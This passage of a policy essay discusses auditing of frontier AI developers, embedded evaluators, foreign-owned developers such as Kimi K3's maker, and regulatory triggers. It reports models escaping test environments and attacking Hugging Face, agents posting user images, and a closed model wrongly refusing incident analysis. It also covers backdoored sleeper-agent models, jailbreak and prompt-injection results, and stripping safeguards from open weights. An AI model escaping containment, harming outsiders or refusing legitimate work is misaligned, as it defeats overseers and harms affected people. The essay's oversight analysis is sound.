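| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information |
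| Speaking about limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

As written, Anthropic's terms are more generous. It encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, and it can redact only certain categories of information, which gives it less control than a company that can remove anything confidential. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within a category. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. The new terms also limit redaction more than those of the research-speed study, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. They might have kept more of that study's evidence public, depending on how Anthropic interprets the categories.

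OpenAI's assessors have smaller assignments with fixed end dates. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. Apollo will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could spot it in the models' written reasoning.

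In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but approves of the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily. By December 4 Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

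Outsiders know about this dispute because Apollo had secured the right to describe the limits of its work. Without that right, a vague report from Apollo in the spring might have looked reassuring. Brundage and colleagues suggest going further and adopting a rule from accounting, under which auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without good reason. In a voluntary programme the auditor has little power to insist on that, because the company can end the arrangement. A statutory auditor in Illinois would have somewhat more power, because the developer needs a completed audit to comply with the law.

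### Public or private auditors

All these evaluators are private organisations, an arrangement that Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues questioned in a 2024 paper, *Public vs Private Bodies*. They compared auditing in nine industries, including nuclear safety and life sciences, and found that the right division of work between public and private bodies depends on how severe the risk is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. Because all three are high for frontier AI, they want government bodies to take a direct part in the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could handle the rest, such as audits of governance and security and tests that use a model only as a customer would.

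Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations, with governments setting the rules and accrediting the auditors. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees, far more than the 36 that the European Commission's evaluation unit had when it started enforcement. Both groups want some public control, and they differ mainly over who should handle the most sensitive information.

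Private nonprofits have so far had the deepest access, because companies chose to let them in. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could fund such evaluators and secure their access and independence.

### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and a level 3 or 4 audit several million dollars a year. Salaries alone come close to these figures. Apollo's six people worked for four months, or two person-years, which comes to $600,000 at an assumed $300,000 per person per year.

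A $1 million audit is cheap for these companies. It equals 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. If ten developers each paid for a level 2 audit, the total would be about $10 million a year.

Audits are limited more by the supply of skilled evaluators than by money. Ten developers with six evaluators each would need 60 people who understand frontier models, can tell a good experiment from a bad one and have no financial tie to the company. METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and in early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment that also covered Google and Meta. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work, including risk assessment. Large consultancies could supply more staff, but Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face,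 has argued that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

An audit also takes up the time of the developer's own staff, who have to answer questions, find records and explain what the numbers mean. Safety researchers are often best placed to do this, and their time is already short. Cooley tells developers to start well before 2028, because governance that an auditor can examine takes a long time to build.

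Audits also create security risks that are harder to measure in dollars, because every evaluator with access to a secret is another possible route for a thief. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up a large bill, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use a code name for the model. These rules protect the developer but leave fewer colleagues able to check the work.

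Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues also describe trials of secure computing environments in which neither side can see the other's secrets. The trials have involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

### What auditors missed in 2026

Audits of internal practices should be judged mainly by whether they would have caught the year's most alarming events, in which models got out of their developers' test environments. OpenAI learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face only days after it had ended. There were other cases besides that one and Anthropic's. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that from late August such cases came to light every week or two. He links to TechCrunch reports, including one about a swarm of OpenAI agents on the open internet and another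 about OpenAI agents that posted 53 user images online, both without the company's knowledge. In some cases developers noticed only weeks afterwards.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual kind of outside test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release, and this attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, and that models may notice when they are being tested. It concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo hoped to become such an evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

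METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early pilot that came closer to the problem. METR set out to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents that developers use inside their own companies, and all four participants gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. But the assessment covered only the four weeks to March 16. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was still unreleased then, and METR had no view of the test in which it escaped.

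A yearly audit has the same weakness. If an Illinois auditor finishes in January and the developer starts using a new model internally in March, no auditor will examine that model for another ten months. Brundage and colleagues would match the schedule to how quickly things change, with a governance review once or twice a year, an extra review for each major training run, release or incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily. They also warn against auditing only the best-behaved system. A developer may run dozens of models, and a clean report on its main product is weak evidence about a research version with its filters switched off, like the models in the Hugging Face case.

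Even evaluators who work inside a company would not necessarily have stopped the escapes. Six people cannot watch every test, and OpenAI's own staff, who had complete access, did not notice. An auditor could have examined the arrangements that failed by checking whether the test environment had a route to the internet, whether anyone was watching its outgoing traffic, and how long an alarm would take to reach someone with the authority to stop the test. An auditor could also run a drill in which a harmless program tries to leave the test environment, and time how long the staff take to notice. Companies already test their network security in a similar way, by hiring specialists to break in. Later auditors can compare their results with the time recorded in the drill, which works even when nobody can say how dangerous the model is.

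The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes audits that rely on monitoring more difficult. Evaluators also run powerful agents of their own, and METR has begun searching its past tests for cases where agents attacked outsiders. An initial scan had found none by the end of August. According to one of the reports Sizov links to, Anthropic responded to its escapes by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

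## Foreign-controlled developers: exclusion or inspection

Several foreign technology companies have offered to open their code, data or management to inspection to reassure governments that distrust their owners. Britain accepted such an offer from Huawei but later excluded the company from 5G networks. The United States turned down offers from Kaspersky and TikTok, yet it lets foreign companies own some of its defence contractors. Since July 2026 the United States has faced a similar choice between excluding and inspecting Chinese AI models.

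### Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, began supplying British networks in 2005. In 2010 it opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance could examine its source code. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, an arrangement a parliamentary committee objected to in 2013. From 2014 an oversight board led by a senior British intelligence official supervised the centre and reported every year. An accounting firm also checked each year whether Huawei's head office was interfering, and found no major concerns.

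The inspectors' most basic problem was that they could not show they were reading the right code. Converting the same source code twice should give the same program, but Huawei's process was so untidy that the centre could not reliably reproduce the software running in British networks. Finding no flaws in the source therefore proved little about the equipment in use. The code the inspectors did read was poor. The board's 2019 report describes one base-station product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, along with 304 partial copies of 14 versions. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. British officials thought the defects came from bad engineering, not from the Chinese state.

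In January 2020 the British government compromised by keeping Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capping its share of the rest at 35 percent. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials expected Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and concluded that they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. It estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion in total.

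President Trump claimed credit for the decision, but it is hard to know how much American pressure mattered compared with the technical argument. No inspector had found a back door. Ten years of access gave officials detailed and often embarrassing knowledge of Huawei's products that they could not have obtained otherwise, but it did much less to improve the products. The 2019 report found no material progress on the faults that the board had raised a year earlier.

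### Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Moscow company that makes antivirus software. In 2017 its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, offered to let American officials read the company's source code. That September the Department of Homeland Security nevertheless ordered civilian agencies to remove its products, and Congress soon banned them by law across the federal government. In 2018 the company opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich where governments and business customers could review its code, and it later opened others. It also moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland.

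Antivirus software has to read nearly every file on a computer. It uploads suspicious ones for analysis and downloads new detection rules many times a day. In 2014 Kaspersky's program did this on the home computer of a National Security Agency worker, and copied an archive of secret American hacking tools because it recognised them as malware. The company says it deleted the archive on discovering what it was. US newspapers reported that Russian intelligence had used the software to find such files, which the company denies. A source code review would have found only an upload feature that worked as designed, because the danger lay in who chose which files to look for, and a single update could change that choice.

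In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's products from the whole US market. According to the Just Security essay *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the department reasoned that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, so the software's privileged access was an unacceptable risk however well it performed. Kaspersky had offered to let a trusted outside body verify its products and updates, but the department decided that no such measure would be enough. Because the decision did not depend on a flaw in the code, a better audit result would not have changed it.

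### TikTok

TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, made a much larger offer in August 2022, when it gave the US government a draft security agreement of about 90 pages. Under the draft, a separate American subsidiary with government-approved directors would control US users' data. Oracle, an American cloud company, would host the service and examine its source code. If TikTok broke the agreement, the government could suspend the app in the United States.

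Officials rejected the draft for several reasons. Engineers in China would still have worked on the system that recommends videos, and some American data would still have gone to China under agreed exceptions. Officials also doubted that anyone could check compliance. The software had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle estimated it would need three years to review, and ByteDance kept changing the code. And they did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith, partly because the company admitted in December 2022 that employees had used TikTok data to try to identify journalists' sources.

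In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. Under one of the law's tests, a company is controlled by a foreign adversary if people or firms from that country own at least 20 percent of it. TikTok sued, arguing that the agreement it had proposed to the government was a less drastic remedy. A federal appeals court upheld the law that December, accepting that the executive branch had studied the agreement for years and was better placed than a court to judge whether it would work. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. It relied on TikTok's collection of data from 170 million Americans, and held that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive alternative.

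President Trump then postponed enforcement several times. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the legal limit. Under the new ownership, Oracle still stores the data and checks the software, much as the rejected agreement provided. The venture is to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data, but ByteDance licenses that system to the venture, so some members of Congress doubt that the separation is complete.

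### Foreign owners of defence contractors

The Pentagon accepts inspection instead of requiring a change of owner. An American company that handles classified information can have a foreign parent if it agrees to measures that limit the parent's influence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees these contractors, chooses the measures according to how much power the parent has.

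| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| Holds shares but cannot appoint a director | The board formally bars the owner from classified information |
| Can appoint a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement, with at least one independent American director |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement, under which independent American directors outnumber the owner's representatives |
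| Controls the company, and the government wants it kept at a distance | Proxy agreement or voting trust, under which American citizens cast the owner's votes |

Under a special security agreement, the independent directors hold security clearances, need the agency's approval, and review visits between the company and its parent. The company separates its computer networks from the parent's, monitors communications between the two, and reports to the agency every year. If it breaks the agreement, it can lose its clearance and with it the ability to win classified work. BAE Systems, a British company, owns one of the Pentagon's larger suppliers under such an agreement.

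TikTok's draft agreement borrowed many of these devices but had a different result, partly because classified information is easier to isolate than TikTok's software. Officials know which documents and rooms to protect, and the contractor's staff and servers are in the United States, whereas TikTok's software came from the engineers the agreement was supposed to keep out. The other reason is nationality. Officials applying the contractor rules must weigh the foreign government's security agreements with Washington and its record of espionage against the United States. A Chinese parent would do badly on both, whatever controls it offered. So even for contractors, inspection only supplements a rule based on the owner's nationality, by settling the terms for owners from friendly countries.

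A Chinese AI developer with its engineers in Beijing has no American subsidiary to separate from its parent company. But if it publishes a model's weights, an American company can run the model on its own servers, where the developer can neither read users' data nor push an update. This separates the developer from users more completely than anything ByteDance offered. It removes the main danger in the Kaspersky case, but it doesn't settle what the weights contain or who else can use them.

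### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models, and Moonshot published its weights on July 27.

American officials quickly accused Moonshot of cheating. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, said the company had used advanced chips, both directly and through data centres in Thailand, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling other models and credited its own innovations. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late for distilling it to help much. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports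 that other researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence.

Lambert's objection concerns one teacher and one model, but the government's case later broadened. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly said that six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. In a November report, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators and the House select committee on China wrote that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from.

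Those claims are more plausible than the claim about Fable 5 and K3, because American developers have logs of what suspicious accounts requested. Outsiders cannot see the logs, so for much of this they must trust companies that compete with Moonshot and a government that wants to contain it.

Chinese models had already spread widely by then. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that in October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

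### What Washington considered

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the administration had tried to impose de facto bans on Chinese models before K3 revived those efforts. A 2025 plan, described in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. By the summer of 2026 the options also included emergency economic powers, a ban on government use, warning letters from regulators and the Entity List.

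The Entity List is poorly suited to this problem because it restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, and downloading a Chinese model is an import. Listing Moonshot could cut off its access to American chips, software and technical help, and might frighten its American partners. But Just Security's essay on regulating Chinese models calls the use of export controls against imports puzzling. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025 and has continued to publish models.

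By late November the administration had restricted none of the Chinese open-weight models. According to AsiaOne, Treasury and White House officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The officials hoped this would discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. A voluntary testing framework that the White House and American developers agreed on in the summer expressly exempts open models that are already public.

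Congress has focused on government purchases. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a bill that would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence budget would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department, covering ten named developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. That ban would also cover "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a banned model through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Neither measure had become law by mid-October.

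The clause on derivatives shows how an identity-based rule has to change once weights are public. An exporter can, with effort, trace a company's owners, but developers can rename a model and modify its weights several times before it reaches a customer. A start-up might fine-tune Kimi, merge the result with an American model and sell the product under its own brand. The agency that buys it would have to ask the start-up what it had used, and the start-up might have bought the model from somebody else. There is also no obvious unit for measuring how much Chinese training makes a model "substantially" Chinese.

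### The companies divide

On July 24 Nvidia and 24 other companies urged the government to preserve access to open-weight models. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, points out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, so they had little to lose from cheap competitors, and that Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs such models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that nearly 200 start-ups also protested. OpenAI and Google did not join at first but later backed the industry's position, although both sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

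Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 27 statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He considered the greater danger to be an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI and using it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are public or whether American businesses use them, since the most dangerous model might go only to the Chinese army. The lesser danger, in his view, is that someone uses a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A ban on use by American businesses would not prevent that either, he argued, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

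Amodei would instead withhold powerful chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic has an interest in stopping distillation because its own models have been distilled, and Just Security's essay suggests that the company wants to use the measure to remove its cheapest rivals. Amodei does not ask for that in his statement, though an effective penalty for distillation could have the same effect on a company such as Moonshot. Anthropic also has its own identity-based rule. Since September 2025 it has refused to sell to companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from China and certain other countries.

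Companies can act against distillation of their models without any rule on nationality. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic restricted how users can alter a conversation's history, limited suspicious accounts and banned tens of thousands of them. The company said these measures cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 percent, but also lost it some sales and inconvenienced honest customers.

Excluding foreign-controlled developers can harm safety as well as business. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the platform first tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own servers. Under a ban on Chinese models, Hugging Face could not have used the model that helped it investigate an American developer's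 accident.

### What a published model reveals

Testers need no permission to examine a model whose weights are public. They can run as many copies as they can afford, remove the safeguards, and study the weights directly. They also avoid the problem that the Banbury inspectors could not solve, because they can confirm that their copy is identical to the one a customer downloaded by comparing a short code computed from each file.

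The first official test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on July 23, four days before the model's weights were released. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested only cyber abilities, and ran a limited selection of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

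In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, counting partial progress, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, and K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 percent. The network had no defenders, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies. The model's safeguards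 did not stop it from attempting any of this.

CAISI has tested other Chinese models more broadly. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, agents built on the most secure one were 12 times as likely as American reference models to follow planted malicious instructions, according to TechRepublic. In a separate test using a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models also lagged behind the American ones on performance and cost. These results are useful to a business choosing a model, and producing them required no cooperation from anyone in China.

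Testing is less likely to catch behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. That may be a side effect of training, but a developer could build in something similar on purpose. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Nobody can yet rule out a hidden trigger by reading a model's trillions of weights the way programmers can read source code line by line.

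### What only the developer can show

Published weights reveal little about how a model was trained. They show how many parameters the model uses for each token but not how many tokens it trained on. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. If it trained on 30 trillion, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^25, well above it. The files would look the same in both cases, so an official would need the developer's records to know whether the model was covered.

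NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 to its customers, lists as undisclosed the size of the model's training data and how Moonshot collected and labelled it. Examining the weights cannot settle the distillation dispute either. If K3 sometimes writes like Claude, it may have learned from Claude directly or from the large amount of Claude's text that other people have posted online.

Outsiders also cannot check compliance with most of what the frontier AI laws require. Someone who downloads K3 cannot tell whether Moonshot tested it for biological risks before release, whether staff can raise concerns, whether an unreleased model has ever escaped its test environment, or how well Moonshot protects its next model. Security matters less for a model that the company is about to give away, but a developer may keep its strongest models private or hold them back for months.

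Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine the model closely but gives them no access to the company. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, evaluators work inside the company, but the public cannot examine the weights. Either kind of access would tell an inspector little about whether Moonshot was under secret orders.

### Practice rules for open weights

A practice-based rule can apply to an open-weight developer as it does to any other until release. The company can assess risks, test the model, keep records and report accidents. Once the weights are public, duties to watch for misuse or correct faults have little effect, because the model runs on other people's machines.

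Safeguards also count for less in open-weight models. CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. The House investigators estimate that removing them takes a few thousand dollars of computing power. Testing an open model with its safeguards on therefore measures how it responds to honest users. To learn what an attacker could do, testers have to remove the safeguards first, and a safety framework for open weights should judge the model in that state. A closed model with the same abilities might be acceptable because its developer can refuse requests and ban users. This rule would be stricter for open models, regardless of the developer's nationality.

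The EU already applies rules on developers' practices to foreign developers that publish weights. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk, and it requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Officials can contact the representative, but this doesn't give them access to an office in Beijing, and a fine may not deter a company with few assets in Europe.

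K3 is easy to download. According to NVIDIA's listing, Moonshot uses a four-bit format for the weights, so all 2.8 trillion take up about 1.4 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in a little over three hours. When Britain banned Huawei, officials knew which masts carried the equipment, and each piece stayed in place until an engineer removed it, whereas anyone who keeps a copy of K3 can make another.

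Running the model is harder because the weights alone fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, so most people rent access from a hosting company. A government could make hosts drop a model overnight, which would cut off ordinary businesses, but criminals and foreign states could still use their own copies or a host in another country. The House investigators cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

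Hosting also brings back some of the dependence that published weights seemed to remove. Moonshot's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. An American cloud company would have to negotiate terms with Moonshot that its customers might never see. Beijing could intervene too. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Beijing could stop Moonshot's next release but could not recall K3.

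### Testing every capable model alike

Just Security's essay on Chinese models proposes testing every capable model, American or Chinese, instead of judging models by nationality. The tests would cover help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Models that passed could enter the US market, but could be removed if they failed later tests. Claims of intellectual property theft would go to the International Trade Commission, which can already block imports that infringe American rights. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also opposes barring open models based on their country of origin.

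China already requires any developer, Chinese or foreign, to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the country's content rules before offering it to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard illustrates the method. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should. The review mainly covers political and social content, so passing it is little evidence of whether K3 could help a hacker. But the requirement weakens any complaint from Beijing that testing foreign models is unfair in principle.

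The other Just Security essay, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also starts with testing, but it would use the results to justify restrictions on particular developers or uses. It would have CAISI, with a budget of about $60 million a year, test models against published standards, which would include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as weak security. On the evidence so far, it predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. The two essays mostly agree about what testers should do with a hacking benchmark but disagree about whether a Chinese model that passed it would still be a threat, for instance because it repeated Beijing's version of history to millions of users or displaced American open models. A safety test cannot resolve that disagreement, and a government that means to exclude Chinese models anyway would do better to say so than to add criteria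 until they fail.

Even a purely technical test would need a pass mark, and the joint assessment of K3 did not set one. If the pass mark were "weaker than the best closed models", K3 would have passed easily in July, but that margin may not last. According to the House investigators, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. A regulator that had approved Zhipu's earlier model would have learned little about the new one, and would have had to decide on it before its weights were released.

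That timing is the weakest point of the proposal. American developers can hardly avoid a test before release, because they have offices and customers within reach of a US regulator. But Moonshot could publish a model in China and leave others to bring it to the United States. The American agency would then be testing a model that anyone could already download. To test it before release, the agency would need the weights some weeks earlier, which would require consent from Moonshot or Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective and thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would endanger China too. Just Security's first essay would ideally have a neutral international agency do the testing, with every government accepting the results.

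## The rules compared on the same developers

All the rules have gaps. For example, a testing rule cannot bind a laboratory that publishes its model in China before anyone tests it. The gaps are easiest to see when we apply the rules to the same developers, so the table uses five invented developers with invented figures. In this comparison, each has a model that could help an untrained person carry out a serious cyberattack, so any rule that leaves out a developer misses a dangerous one.

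| Developer | Situation | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large US laboratory | Sells access online | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Open-weight laboratory | Chinese-owned, in China; publishes its weights | 8 × 10^25 | $200 million | $600 million |
| Relocated firm | Moved its head office and holding company from Shanghai to Singapore; most engineers stayed behind | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
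| Distilling start-up | American; trained its model on a stronger model's outputs | 3 × 10^24 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Internal-use firm | American; uses its best model only in its own research | 2 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $4.5 billion |

The ownership trigger covers a developer if its head office or ultimate parent is in China. The relocated firm has no Chinese shareholder above 10 percent. The compute trigger covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The revenue trigger covers any company that has built a general-purpose model and had more than $500 million in revenue last year. The capability trigger covers a developer once a test shows its model has the dangerous capability.

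| | Ownership | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million revenue | Tested capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large US laboratory | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Open-weight laboratory | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered, but after release |
| Relocated firm | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered, but after release |
| Distilling start-up | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered only if somebody thinks to test it |
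| Internal-use firm | Missed | Covered, if it reports the run | Covered | Covered only if it reports its own tests |

The ownership trigger covers only one of the five developers, the one whose offices American officials are least able to inspect. The compute test does better than the revenue test, but only because it covers the relocated firm. The three state laws use both tests, so they would place their heavy duties on the large laboratory and the internal-use firm and lighter ones on the relocated firm. The EU's 10^25 threshold would also cover the open-weight laboratory but miss the start-up. The capability trigger seems best in principle because it measures the danger itself, but in two cases the result comes late and in two it may never come.

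### What an audit would add

Every rule except the ownership trigger covers the large US laboratory. An audit requirement would be easy to enforce against it because the company has its staff, customers and assets in the United States. Illinois will require an audit from 2028.

Neither the compute trigger nor the revenue trigger covers the open-weight laboratory. An audit would mainly reveal what can't be learned from its published weights, such as how well staff guard the next model, but an American agency could hardly enforce one in China. The agency could instead require American companies that host the model to test it with its safeguards removed before they sell access. This requirement would be enforceable but would not cover private copies.

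An auditor could check who can change the relocated firm's model and which city they log in from, which a share register doesn't show. Congress could make the audit a condition of selling to American customers, much as the Pentagon sets conditions for contractors with foreign parents. A firm with $300 million in revenue would probably accept a $1 million audit to keep a large market. But the auditor would need to interview engineers in Shanghai, and Chinese officials could forbid them to answer. The audit also wouldn't uncover a secret order from those officials.

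The law can easily reach the distilling start-up, but officials may not know it exists. Even a basic audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $300,000 to $600,000, would cost 6 to 12 percent of its revenue. The company most likely to notice the start-up is the one whose model it copied. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of legislative proposals from June, would create channels for developers to report distillation to the government and to one another. These channels would not help if the start-up had copied an open-weight model on its own machines, because nobody else would have a log of it.

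An audit would add the most at the firm that uses its model only internally. Outside testers cannot buy access to the model, so the auditor might be the only independent person ever to see it. The firm has plenty of assets to pay a fine. If it hid the model, only the more expensive kinds of audit would be likely to find it. The hardware would be harder to hide, because training with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 65,000 H100 chips.

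### A rough way to count the cost

The following expression is an illustration, not an estimate:

yearly cost = (C × developers covered) + (B × harmless developers covered) + (D × dangerous developers missed)

C is the cost of checking one developer. B is the burden on a harmless developer, mostly staff time and delay. D is the expected yearly harm from one dangerous developer that nobody checks. If such a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster, D is $20 million.

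Now imagine 200 developers, of which 12 are dangerous.

| Rule | Covered | Harmless but covered | Dangerous but missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | 40 | 37 | 9 |
| Revenue | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Compute | 20 | 11 | 3 |
| Check every developer | 200 | 188 | 0 |

The last rule represents a capability trigger, since a regulator can find all the dangerous models only by testing every developer's models. If C and B are both $1 million, the compute rule costs 20 + 11 + (3 × 20), or $91 million a year. The next table gives the totals, in millions of dollars, for three audit prices and for a world in which dangerous abilities have spread.

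| Rule | Deep audits (C = 10, B = 1) | Ordinary audits (C = 1, B = 1) | Cheap audits (C = 0.1, B = 0.1) | Ordinary audits, 40 dangerous developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | 617 | 257 | 188 | 670 |
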